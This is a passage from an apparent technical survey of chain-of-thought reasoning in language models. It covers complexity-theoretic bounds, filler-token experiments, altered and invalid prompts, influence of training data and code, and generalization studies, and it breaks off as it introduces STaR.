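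Tracking the order of five cups belongs in the third row because a machine needs only 120 states to do it, one for each possible order. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps helps. They also note that running a large model a polynomial number of times is likely to be impractical.

Formally, let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the problems that some transformer can solve with $t(n)$ intermediate tokens. Then

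$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

$\mathsf{TIME}$ and $\mathsf{SPACE}$ are the sets of problems that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can solve within the given number of operations or amount of memory, up to constant factors. The left side means that the model can simulate one machine operation with each token it writes. A second upper bound limits the time to roughly $t(n)^2 + n^2$.

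The lower bounds on what the model can compute need more assumptions than the upper bounds. They assume idealized attention, which divides its weight equally among the tokens it selects, and an attention mask that hides each token from itself. They also assume a change in how the network normalizes its internal values. The upper bounds hold with or without these assumptions, so they apply to a wider range of transformers.

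Li and colleagues connected the number of tokens to the size of a circuit. For any polynomial $T(n)$, they proved that

$$\mathsf{SIZE}[T(n)] \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}[T(n), \log n, 1]$$

The left side contains the problems that circuits with about $T(n)$ gates can solve. The terms on the right are the number of written tokens, the width of the network and the number of bits per stored number, again up to constant factors. The network's depth stays fixed. The construction uses one token per gate. For a circuit that computes "not $x_1$, and $x_2$", the model first writes the opposite of $x_1$, then combines it with $x_2$ to write the answer. The numbers that mark each token's position encode the instructions for its gate, so the theorem allows a different network for each input length.

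The cups example matches a result about rearranging five objects. If $\mathsf{NC}^1$ is larger than $\mathsf{TC}^0$, a transformer of fixed depth with log precision needs written steps to decide whether an arbitrarily long list of rearrangements returns five objects to their original order. A number of steps proportional to the list's length is enough. Restricting the list to swaps doesn't avoid the difficulty, because any rearrangement of five cups takes at most four swaps. Five is the smallest number of cups for which the argument works.

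Li and colleagues also showed, for their own type of transformer, why a logarithmic number of steps adds no computational power. A chain of $\log_2 n$ yes-or-no tokens has only $n$ possible versions, so a circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. This method fails for a chain of $n$ such tokens because there are $2^n$ versions, too many to check.

The limit depends on precision. If each stored number has a constant number of bits, and the network rounds after every addition, Li and colleagues' limit is tighter. Such a network cannot tell whether a long enough list of coin flips contains an odd or even number of heads. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes this problem as beyond transformers at any scale, which is too strong as a general claim. With log precision the problem is inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, and Li and colleagues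 report that one layer is enough in practice.

More recent theory removes some of the conditions. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* cites a 2024 paper in which Chen and colleagues prove a limit on multi-layer transformers without relying on an unproven conjecture. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) lists results showing that a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can compute anything a Turing machine can. It also describes work on the minimum number of steps that particular problems require. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues that one long chain of thought can be worth exponentially many short ones. This matters for self-consistency because voting over many short solutions adds computation without making any single solution deeper.

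None of these theorems explains why a model failed the cafeteria problem. They concern inputs that can grow without limit, and that problem requires only one subtraction and one addition. A network with dozens of layers is deep enough to do both in one pass, so the model failed because it had not learned to do so.

### What training finds

The positive theorems prove only that suitable parameters exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that training might never find them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on arithmetic, equations and two dynamic programming problems, with a million examples of each. Three-layer networks that wrote out their steps were right almost every time. Networks of three to five layers that answered directly mostly scored below 60%, although extra layers usually helped. A correct solution to the largest systems of equations, which had five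 variables, took about 500 tokens.

A three-layer network that wrote steps still got more than 95% of the arithmetic right when 30% of its training examples had a missing step and a wrong token. Networks trained on expressions with up to 15 operators also did well on expressions with 16 to 18. But Feng and colleagues trained the networks on complete solutions in a fixed format, so the experiment does not show how a model learns steps from ordinary text or why a prompt elicits them.

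Written solutions might help only because they give the network more to learn from. Li and colleagues tested this with a third group of networks, which saw the correct intermediate results during training but did not feed them back into the input. When the task was to combine rearrangements of five objects, the networks that couldn't use written steps usually scored about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5, while those with written steps learned the task. On addition modulo 7, which has a parallel shortcut, shallow networks that had seen the intermediate results in training did well on moderately long inputs without written steps. Written steps therefore helped most where the theory predicts they would.

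Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine what happens when a model continues for many steps. Both study a simple transformer that estimates the unknown weights in a linear regression and then repeatedly refines its estimate. In Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, the model trains only on direct estimates, and its error after $t$ steps is

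$$w - \hat{w}_t = \left(I - \frac{1}{\alpha}A^{*}S\right)^{t} w$$

Here $w$ is the vector of true weights and $\hat{w}_t$ is the current estimate. The matrix $A^{*}$ comes from training, $S$ comes from the examples in the prompt, and $\alpha$ is the number of those examples per unknown weight. Each step multiplies the error by the same matrix. If that matrix were a single number, 0.8 would leave 11% of the error after ten steps, while 1.1 would increase the error to 2.6 times its starting size. Whether the error shrinks or grows depends on how varied the training tasks were and how many examples the prompt contains. Extra steps can also stop helping without doing harm.

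The second paper, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, trains the model on worked solutions of $K$ steps. The model learns the procedure exactly, and can continue it beyond the length it saw in training, when

$$\varphi = \tau(K-1) > \max\{1,\, 1/\alpha\}$$

where $\tau$ is the number of training tasks per unknown weight. With 100 unknowns and at least 100 examples in each prompt, this takes more than 50 tasks with three-step solutions, or more than 10 with eleven-step solutions. The formula is exact only for very large problems. If the condition fails, small mistakes may add up or each step may magnify earlier ones. When prompts are short, adding more worked steps to the training data can even make long runs worse before it makes them better. These models refine a list of numbers and write no sentences, so the thresholds do not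 carry over to language models. They do show that a procedure can look right for as many steps as the training data covers and then break down.

### Three altered prompts

Written steps give the model more computation and more relevant text, as well as more depth. In 2022, Wei and colleagues tried to separate these effects by testing LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B with three altered prompts, which changed what the examples contained before the answer.

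| What the examples contained | Explanation tested | Result on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| only an equation before the answer | the steps help by producing the calculation | little gain |
| only dots before the answer | extra tokens help by adding computation | about the same as standard prompting |
| the full steps, but after the answer | the steps help by bringing relevant knowledge to mind | about the same as standard prompting |

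For Roger's tennis balls, the equation would be 5 + 2 × 3 = 11. Equations alone improved scores on benchmarks whose problems take only one or two steps. On GSM8K, the right equation is harder to find, and the sentences help the model work out what the numbers refer to. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that most of the serious errors in LaMDA's solutions came from misunderstanding the question.

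The third prompt contained the same reasoning as an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, but the model gave its answer before writing its own steps. The model therefore had to write its steps before answering in order to use them, and reading worked solutions was not enough.

The test with dots is the hardest to interpret. Wei and colleagues used one dot for each character in the equation, far fewer than the number of characters in a full written solution, and the models had presumably not been trained to calculate with dots. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of depth. Every dot is the same whatever the network has computed, so it carries no result back to the bottom layer. This explanation is correct for long serial problems, but a short word problem should not need more depth than a large model already has. For GSM8K, it seems more likely that LaMDA and PaLM had not learned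 to spread computation over meaningless tokens.

The form of the steps may matter more than their logic. Several studies found that examples with incorrect reasoning still improve results, though a model can read a faulty example and then write valid steps of its own. In *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) scored how closely the output of several open models followed a template of quantities from the question, an operation, a new quantity and a statement of the answer. They varied the prompt by borrowing examples written for other benchmarks. Prompts that led models to follow the template more closely also produced higher accuracy on GSM8K, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.92.

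Yang and colleagues conclude that structure matters more than the correctness of individual steps, but a correlation can't establish this. A prompt about sports is a poor example of how to solve an arithmetic problem, which may cause the model both to write fewer calculations and to get fewer answers right. The template includes an operation and its result, so output that follows it also contains more of the intermediate values that later steps can use.

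### Filler tokens

Filler tokens are meaningless text that takes the place of reasoning steps. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that a transformer can learn to use them. They trained a small four-layer network with 34 million parameters to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item is a short row of digits, added column by column without carrying, so 7 + 3 gives 0.

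Take the list 01, 10, 73 and 27. A written solution can give the sum of every pair:

| Pair | Sum |
|---|---|
| 01 and 10 | 11 |
| 01 and 73 | 74 |
| 01 and 27 | 28 |
| 10 and 73 | 83 |
| 10 and 27 | 37 |
| 73 and 27 | 90 |

The last sum, 90, gives 00 when added to 10, so the answer is yes. Because the sums don't depend on each other, the network can compute one at each dot, check every sum against the list in the next layer, and then combine the results from all the dots to determine whether any check succeeded. A list of 12 items has 66 pairs and 220 possible triples, and the dots give the network many more positions where it can work on them in parallel.

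The network solved the task perfectly with dots but did much worse without them, even after five times as many training steps, and the gap grew as the lists became longer. In a second task, the network had to count pairs that add up to zero, but a code at the end of the list changed the meaning of all the earlier digits. Repeating the list as filler let the network process the digits again after seeing the code, and it reached 94%.

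The network had difficulty learning to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues had to train it on a mixture of dots and written solutions that split the problem into independent parts. The network did not learn to use the dots when the written solutions used earlier results to decide what to do next, as people's solutions usually do. A language model that learns from ordinary explanations would have to discover the parallel method by itself.

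Dots also can't replace written steps in general, because they add only parallel work and written steps also add serial work. A circuit can represent a polynomial number of dots with more gates in each layer and no extra layers, so a transformer with filler tokens still solves only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. If the usual conjecture is right, no polynomial number of dots will let the transformer track five cups through arbitrarily long lists.

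### Filler tokens in frontier models

Pfau and colleagues cite tests in which two early commercial models, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 2, did no better with filler tokens than when answering immediately. Some newer models do benefit without special training. Greenblatt reported gains in Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes a test in which counting from 1 to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require combining three facts.

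Brauer and colleagues looked for the same effect in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Both are mixture-of-experts models with over 30 billion active parameters, and neither was trained with reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning, but dots, numbers or letters separated the question from the answer.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, with filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, with filler |
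|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two remembered facts, such as atomic numbers | 21% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Finding the last letter of a capital city's name from its state | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| Solving a chain of equations | 31% | 61% | 18% | 36% |

Every length of filler gave a statistically significant improvement on the equations, though quoting only the best length can exaggerate the effect. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, and scrambled numbers or letters worked less well. Filler before the question did not help, because the model has not yet read the question at that point.

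Brauer and colleagues converted the models' activations at each dot into the token they most resembled. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts correctly, the first fact tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When it was wrong, the two facts were usually still there but the sum was missing. The model also used information held at the dots. When the researchers replaced the activations there with those from a question that had the same number to add but a different fact, that question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th among the model's predictions, and the model gave it as its answer in 13% of cases.

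The pattern with dots still differed from that of a written solution. On the equations with dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as when the model answered at once, but were spread over more positions. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. One would expect this if dots widen a single pass and written steps start a new one.

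It is unclear how often this matters outside such tests. *Think Fast* (2026) tested filler tokens with frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus models, on a broad set of benchmarks and found practically no effect overall, though scores improved on a few tests and fell on others. Repeating the question helped moderately, perhaps for the same reason that repeating the list helped Pfau and colleagues' network. A transformer processes the first part of a question without access to the rest, so a second copy lets it process that part again with access to the whole question.

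Other experiments also gave conflicting results. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler. With ten solved examples in the prompt, most kinds made its model much worse at multiplication, and filler had no effect on a separate arithmetic test. When at least a quarter of the filler was animal names, the model stopped using the short answer format and produced extremely long outputs. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 points on multiple-choice questions for some much smaller open models, but the results depended on the model and the filler.

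The tasks may account for much of the difference. Brauer and colleagues chose problems that break into a few definite lookups and sums, which a model may nearly manage in one pass. Averages over many benchmarks include questions that are hard for other reasons. But the tasks can't explain all of the difference, because a third large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition.

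### Tasks that gain and tasks that lose

If written steps mainly help a model carry results forward, they should help most on problems that have intermediate results. The 2022 scores roughly followed this pattern, with large gains on multi-step arithmetic and little or no gain on one-step problems and general knowledge.

Sprague and colleagues reviewed over 100 papers in 2024 and tested 14 models themselves. They found that chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems. On the MMLU exams, it made almost no difference to accuracy unless the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. Answering a question about a historical date depends on whether the model has learned the date, and writing more text does not supply it.

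Writing out intermediate steps can also lower a model's accuracy. In another study from 2024, Liu and colleagues tested models on tasks where thinking aloud makes people perform worse. In one task, models saw example strings of letters and then judged whether other strings followed the same hidden grammar. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, scored as much as 36 percentage points below GPT-4o. A plausible explanation is that the strings share many small regularities that are hard to put into words, and a model that writes down a simple rule will base its answer on that rule even if it is wrong.

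Both results show that more computation is not always useful. Most benchmark problems are short enough that a single pass could in principle solve them, so the results don't show that steps help only where a single pass can't work. In practice, whether steps help depends on whether the particular model has learned to solve the problem in one pass, which varies between models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the models in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* already did well with direct answers and did not improve when they wrote out steps.

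Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Brauer and colleagues also tested Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, with its written reasoning suppressed. Without written steps or filler tokens, it solved 31% of the chains of equations, compared with 18% for Kimi K2, and it correctly added two remembered facts 39% of the time, compared with 27%. The two models differ in more than their reasoning training, so these figures don't show what caused the difference. They do show that which tasks need a chain of thought depends partly on the model.

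## Where the ability comes from in the training data

OpenAI trained the original GPT-3 only to predict the next token of web pages, books and Wikipedia articles, none of which were labelled as reasoning. The model could still work through sums when a user prompted it to, so it must have learned from ordinary text what useful steps look like, or at least learned the parts needed to produce them.

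One proposal is that intermediate steps help because of how writers divide facts among documents. Wikipedia's page on a country names the capital, and its page on a city describes the climate, but the country's page rarely gives the climate of the capital. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) uses the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" A model that answers immediately has to connect France's capital with an oceanic climate, and few pages mention both. If the model first writes that the capital is Paris, it can predict the climate from the word "Paris", a connection that its training data covers well. The question takes only two lookups, so the limits on a single forward pass in the expressivity theorems don't rule out an immediate answer.

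### Linked variables in local groups

Suppose that A influences B, B influences C, and A has no other route to C. Then

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

A model trained on text that often pairs A with B, and B with C, can combine the two relationships even if A and C never appear together in that text.

For illustration, suppose each variable is 0 or 1, equally often, and neighbours match 90% of the time. If A is 1, then C is also 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A model that was never trained on A and C together has no basis for a direct answer other than 50%. If it goes through B and has learned both links exactly, it gets 82%. If it has learned the links imperfectly and puts each at 86%, it gets 76%, which is still much closer to 82% than 50% is.

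Prystawski and colleagues proved that steps have this advantage in any chain of variables, under some assumptions. The model sees only neighbouring pairs, its training pulls its estimates somewhat towards equal probabilities, and the true probabilities satisfy a symmetry condition. For two variables that are not neighbours,

$$(\text{error with steps})^2 = (1-\lambda)^2 \times (\text{error of direct answer})^2, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

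Here $\lambda$ is the product of one factor per link, each measuring how well the model has learned that link. In the example both factors are 0.9, so $\lambda$ is 0.81 and going through B removes 96% of the squared error. With ten links, each with a factor of 0.9, $\lambda$ falls to 0.35 and the steps remove only 58%. Accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, much as $p^n$ falls as a solution has more steps.

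The experiment used larger, less tidy networks, with 100 variables and 100 random links. For each of ten networks, Prystawski and colleagues trained a transformer with about 33 million parameters from scratch on a million short samples. Each sample gave the values of one variable and others near it in the network, in random order, and left out about a fifth of them. The researchers also chose 25 strongly related pairs in each network and made sure no sample contained both members of a pair.

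They then gave the model the value of one variable in such a pair and asked for the probability that the other was 1. The model answered in four ways:

- In direct prediction, it gave the probability at once.
- In scaffolded generation, the researchers chose the variables that link the pair, and the model filled in their values first.
- In free generation, the model chose which variables to write as well as their values, and continued until it reached the target.
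- In the control, it filled in the values of the same number of irrelevant variables.

Prystawski and colleagues measured error as the mean squared difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones across all the pairs. They call the advantage of relevant steps over direct prediction the "reasoning gap".

When trained on local samples, the model was significantly more accurate with scaffolded or free generation than with direct prediction, while generating irrelevant variables gave no benefit. Free generation did about as well as scaffolded generation, so the model could find useful steps on its own. Direct prediction was already almost perfect for strongly related pairs of variables that had appeared together in training.

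The researchers used two other kinds of training data to test whether the local grouping mattered. In one, each sample contained nearly all the variables. In the other, each sample contained a small group taken from a different network, so the variables in a sample often had little influence on each other.

| What each training sample contained | Error of direct answers on related pairs not kept apart | Chains that fully linked a separated pair | Did steps help on separated pairs? |
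|---|---|---|---|
| variables that are close in the network | 0.003 to 0.004 | 70% | yes |
| nearly all variables | 0.013 | 69% | hardly |
| groups from the wrong network | 0.052 to 0.056 | 34% | no |

The last row is the easiest to explain, because a model that has not learned the individual links has nothing to chain together. The middle row is more surprising, because steps made little difference even though those samples also kept the two members of each test pair apart. Leaving a pair out of the data is therefore not enough for steps to help. The model also has to learn the local links well, and it learned them faster from small groups of closely related variables. With local samples, free generation reached its best accuracy after about 200 million training tokens. A model trained on complete samples needed about 650 million to match that accuracy when answering directly, even though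 its data included every pair.

When the model generated only one or two chains per question, its error was often higher than with direct prediction, and averaging gave a lower error only with more than three chains. This is because each chain uses a single value for each intermediate variable, even though that value is only probable. Self-consistency helps language models for a similar reason. Asking for the capital of France should not need repeated chains, because there is only one answer.

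None of the training samples showed anyone reasoning, and the variables came in random order. The experiment shows that a model can learn to write useful steps from data without worked solutions. However, it used a very simple world, and Prystawski and colleagues picked strongly related pairs because weakly related ones would leave little to gain. They consider their findings most relevant to zero-shot prompting. Large language models can also sometimes combine two remembered facts without writing either down, as the tests with filler tokens showed, so answering directly is harder but not impossible when the facts appear in separate documents.

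### Documents that show procedures

Real training text does contain worked solutions. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which documents a model draws on when it writes out steps. They gave 40 reasoning questions and 40 factual ones to each of two Cohere Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, and simple linear equations.

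The exact way to measure a document's effect would be to train the model again without it. That is far too expensive, so the researchers estimated the effect with an influence function:

$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -\nabla f^{\,T} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x)$$

Here $f$ is the log-probability of the model's answer, including its steps, and $L(x)$ is the model's loss on document $x$. The gradients $\nabla$ describe how each quantity changes with the parameters, and $H$ describes the curvature of the total training loss. A document scores highly if learning to predict it moves the parameters in a direction that makes the answer more likely. Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million documents sampled from the training data, each 512 tokens long, for a total of about 2.5 billion tokens.

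For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger model's. For reasoning questions, the researchers found the answer in the top 500 only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. They counted answers whose steps came from separate documents, such as one with 7 − 4 = 3 and another with 3 × 7 = 21. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample included documents outside the top 500 that contained answers to individual steps.

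Documents that explained a method ranked high instead. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 included documents showing how to calculate a slope in code or mathematical notation, and the smaller model's did for 16. One was a JavaScript function for the equation of a line, which divides `y2 - y1` by `x2 - x1`. A document that helped with one reasoning question also tended to help with others of the same type, such as slope questions with different numbers, whereas most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. The correlation mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with questions that looked similar but required no reasoning.

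The correlations appeared between questions of the same kind and were mostly absent between different kinds of reasoning questions. The study therefore supports the idea that models learn particular procedures from text much more than the idea that they learn a general reasoning skill. Ruis and colleagues also found that shared formatting of the steps explained some of the correlation.

The main doubt is that Ruis and colleagues scored only a small part of the training data, so they may have missed rare documents that matter most for reasoning. If so, the models might rely on a few specific texts. The researchers think this unlikely because the top documents were plainly relevant and the models should not need rare texts to subtract and multiply small numbers. That argument is reasonable for two-step arithmetic but would be weaker for harder problems. The researchers also ignored the effect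 of instruction tuning, although the tuned models generated the answers. Every reasoning answer in the study included steps, so the results do not show whether direct answers draw on different documents.

### Code as a source

Programs are an obvious candidate for text that teaches step-by-step reasoning, because they list operations in order and store intermediate results under names for later use. The strong results of Codex and text-davinci-002 in 2022 encouraged this idea, since both models are linked to training on code.

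Ruis and colleagues found some support for the idea that code contributes to this ability. Documents from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites that includes a large one for programmers, appeared among the most influential about ten times as often as chance would predict. Other sources of code appeared about twice as often. But code was over-represented to a similar degree at the bottom of the ranking, among the documents that made the answers less likely. Code therefore strongly influences these answers in both directions, and the researchers could not say which properties make it helpful or harmful.

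Training two models that differ only in their data is a more direct test. Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), also at Cohere, did this in *To Code, or Not To Code?* and reported that adding code improved results on natural-language reasoning tasks by up to a relative 8.2%. The gain is modest, and the experiment did not measure the benefit of writing steps. A large amount of code may help, but the original GPT-3 is evidence that models can learn to write useful steps without it. OpenAI did not add a dedicated collection of code to GPT-3's training data, though web pages contain some, and worked examples still greatly improved the base model's score on MultiArith.

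### Step-by-step answers without a special prompt

If a base model has already learned these procedures, some step-by-step answers should be among its probable outputs. Wang and Zhou (2024), of Google DeepMind, looked for them in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting*. They gave a model a question with no worked examples and no instruction to reason. They then generated several answers, usually ten including the ordinary greedy one, each starting from a different one of the model's most probable first tokens and decoded greedily after that.

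In one question, the speaker has 3 apples, the father has 2 more than that, and the model has to find how many they have together. The most probable answer was 5, which is only the father's share. Some alternatives began differently, worked out that the father has 5, added 3 and reached the correct total of 8. The model already assigned some probability to these answers, but greedy decoding never produced them.

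Finding a good answer among ten requires a way to choose without knowing which is correct. Wang and Zhou measured how far the model preferred each token of the final answer to its closest rival:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t \in a}\left(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\right)$$

The sum runs over the tokens of the answer $a$, and $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the two highest probabilities at each position. For example, $\Delta$ is 0.90 if the model gives the top number 93% and the runner-up 3%, but 0.15 if it gives them 40% and 25%. Answers that followed written steps tended to have a higher $\Delta$. For 88 of the first 100 GSM8K questions, the continuation with the highest $\Delta$ contained steps.

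Choosing answers this way raised the GSM8K score of Google's PaLM 2 base model from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the 67.8% that its instruction-tuned version scored with greedy decoding. For Mistral-7B, a much smaller open model, the score rose from 9.9% to 25.1%. Both models could therefore produce correct solutions to many problems they got wrong by default, and tuning or prompting mainly had to make those solutions more likely.

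The method worked less well on artificial tasks that required several steps in an unfamiliar form. Useful continuations were hard to find on these tasks, and worked examples in the prompt helped more. The models also date from 2023, after chain-of-thought examples had spread across the web, so the result does not establish how often the 2020 GPT-3 produced such continuations.

### Whether the prompt teaches or selects

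A prompt could teach the model a new procedure or select one it already has. The success of "Let's think step by step" is evidence that prompts select, but a prompt with eight worked examples is harder to classify because it shows both a format and correct reasoning.

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Boshi Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) prompted a model with examples that contained invalid reasoning. In one of the original examples, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. A valid solution adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The altered solution subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. With such examples, the model kept over 80% of the performance it had with valid ones, and it usually wrote coherent solutions to new problems.

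Performance fell much further when the steps in the examples referred to objects and numbers that were not in the question, or when they came in the wrong order. The model seems to have learned from the examples to use the quantities in the question and build towards the answer, while relying on its training for the arithmetic. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, the 2023 paper on BIG-Bench Hard, likewise found that logically invalid examples gave most of the benefit of valid ones.

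These studies used only a few examples per prompt, and the number matters. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, tested faulty prompts with up to 40 examples. For GSM8K, they swapped the operators in the steps but kept the final answers, so "5 + 6 = 11" would become "5 − 6 = 11". For questions about dates, they shifted the dates in the reasoning by 30 days. The faulty steps made little difference with four or five examples, but with 40, accuracy on both tasks fell by about half.

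On the coin puzzle, even many faulty steps did almost no harm, but wrong final answers lowered accuracy. When "yes" and "no" were swapped in the examples' answers, an 8-billion-parameter model increasingly swapped them in its own. With only two possible answers, the swap is a clear rule that the model can copy. The wrong answers to GSM8K math problems were random numbers, which follow no such rule, and accuracy there fell more gradually.

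A simple way to reconcile the results is to treat the prompt as evidence about what kind of document the model is continuing. Xie and colleagues (2021) proposed a theory of this sort in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. If each example is $r$ times as likely in one kind of document as in another, then after $n$ examples

$$\text{new odds} = \text{original odds} \times r^{\,n}$$

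A calculation with invented numbers shows how five bad examples can be harmless and 40 damaging. Suppose that documents full of false arithmetic are a million times rarer than sound ones, and that each faulty example doubles the odds that the document is one of the false ones. After five examples, the odds are still about 31,000 to 1 that the document is sound, but after 40 they are about a million to 1 that it is not. A real model changes more gradually than this.

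On this view, selection and teaching differ in degree. A few examples select a familiar kind of text, while many can override what the model learned in training.

Examples can also elicit a style of solution that the model would not otherwise use. Yang and colleagues took long solutions written by reasoning models, including checks and second attempts, and used them as examples for Meta's open 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The table gives GSM8K accuracy, with average output length in brackets.

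| Examples in the prompt | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| short, written by people | 26.8% (92 tokens) | 77.0% (114 tokens) |
| long, from a small distilled DeepSeek model | 45.7% (364 tokens) | 82.5% (377 tokens) |
| longer still, from the reasoning model QwQ-32B | 34.5% (650 tokens) | 62.0% (702 tokens) |

The base model gained 19 points when only the examples changed, so its trouble with the short examples was partly due to format. But the longest outputs were not the best, and for the tuned model they were worse than short outputs. The prompt could elicit longer reasoning without making a small model reliable at it.

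### Problems unlike the training data

If prompts mostly select from what a model learned in training, chain-of-thought reasoning should fail when the model learned nothing suitable. Chengshuai Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argued for a strong form of this claim in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They held that the steps reproduce patterns from the training data and only look like reasoning, so they fail when a problem departs from those patterns.

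Nobody outside the major companies knows exactly what text large models were trained on, so it is hard to tell whether a problem is new to them. The researchers therefore trained very small transformers from scratch, with four layers and only 32 numbers to represent each token. The task used strings of four letters and two operations. One replaces every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other rotates the string, so ABCD becomes BCDA. Each problem applied two operations in turn, and the model wrote the intermediate string before the final one.

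Two operations give four ordered combinations. The model got every answer right on combinations from its training data. When it was trained on three combinations and tested on the fourth, only about 0.01% of its answers were exactly right, although its training had covered both operations. Changing the length of the strings or the format of the prompt also greatly reduced accuracy. A very small amount of further training on the missing combination restored it. Zhao's team took this as evidence that training extends the range of familiar patterns without giving the model a general ability.

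In a 2025 blog post, *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objected that the design leaves out most of what people mean by reasoning, because the letter problems offer no alternatives to weigh and no chance to notice a mistake and change course. He also thought the networks were too small to support conclusions about abilities that appear in much larger models, and asked how well people handle problems unlike those they have practised.

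The objection about size is fair but incomplete, because Prystawski and colleagues' networks were also small and did combine familiar links in new ways. Variety in the training data may explain the difference better. Prystawski and colleagues' samples covered many overlapping groups of variables in random order, which favored learning each link separately. A network that sees only three combinations of two operations can fit its training data perfectly by learning each combination as a single pattern. Small transformers trained on many different sums have also extended their procedures a little, as Nye and colleagues found with nine- and ten-digit additions.

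The letter experiments are good evidence that a model can write fluent steps without having learned a procedure that carries over to new cases, but weak evidence about how far large language models can generalize, because those models train on an enormous variety of combinations. Even if the argument is right in principle, it is hard to test. When a large model solves an unusual problem, a critic can always suppose that something similar was in its training data, and nobody can check without access to that data.

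### Why older models answered immediately

Wang and Zhou's results leave open why a model usually starts with the answer, even though it is more accurate when it writes steps and gives some probability to doing so. *NN Inner Monologue* speculates that the reason is that text showing its working is "highly unusual" in the training data. People do their calculations on paper or in their heads and publish the result. Quizzes, answer keys and most forum replies give the answer right after the question. A base model reproduces this habit because its training rewards likely text, whether or not that text is a good way for a neural network to solve a problem.

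The conjecture fits the apples example, where the short answer was more probable than the correct longer one. If rarity is the cause, models should begin to write steps unprompted once their training data contains more of them.

That has since happened, although several things changed at once. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, training on model-written solutions was standard by 2023. Instruction tuning also taught models to explain their answers, and people posted a great deal of model-written reasoning online, which could then be included in later training data.

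In a 2025 post, Maini tried to date the change in OpenAI's models by asking them about a seahorse emoji. No such emoji exists, but many models answer that it does. Older models gave a wrong answer. Newer ones, including versions that OpenAI does not present as reasoning models, often produce the wrong symbol, label it a mistake and try again in the same reply. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* describes the post as measuring the rise of inner-monologue data in OpenAI models from June 2023 to August 2025. Maini's explanation is that OpenAI began to include reasoning text in the training data for its ordinary models, which then learned to write out their reasoning.

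The change in behaviour is easy to observe, but the explanation is an inference about data that OpenAI has not published. Instruction tuning on a reasoning model's outputs or reinforcement learning could produce the same replies. Developers can also train a strong model without copying another developer's reasoning text. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it trained MAI-Thinking-1, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion active parameters, from scratch without distillation from other companies' models. It credits much of the model's performance to reinforcement learning and reports a score of 97.0% on the 2025 AIME.

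The software developer Ronacher explains that GPT-OSS writes its analysis in one marked part of the response and its final answer in the next. A researcher who repeats the 2022 comparison on such a model cannot assume that leaving out "let's think step by step" will produce a direct answer. The researcher must also stop the model from writing steps and check that it has not put them in the answer instead.

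## From prompted reasoning to trained reasoning

In March 2022, two months after Wei and colleagues released their paper on chain-of-thought prompting, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described a way to train a model to write its steps unprompted, using chains of thought that it had written itself. Solutions written by people are expensive, and prompting alone usually gave lower scores than training a model on a large set of answers. STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, needs only a few worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers.

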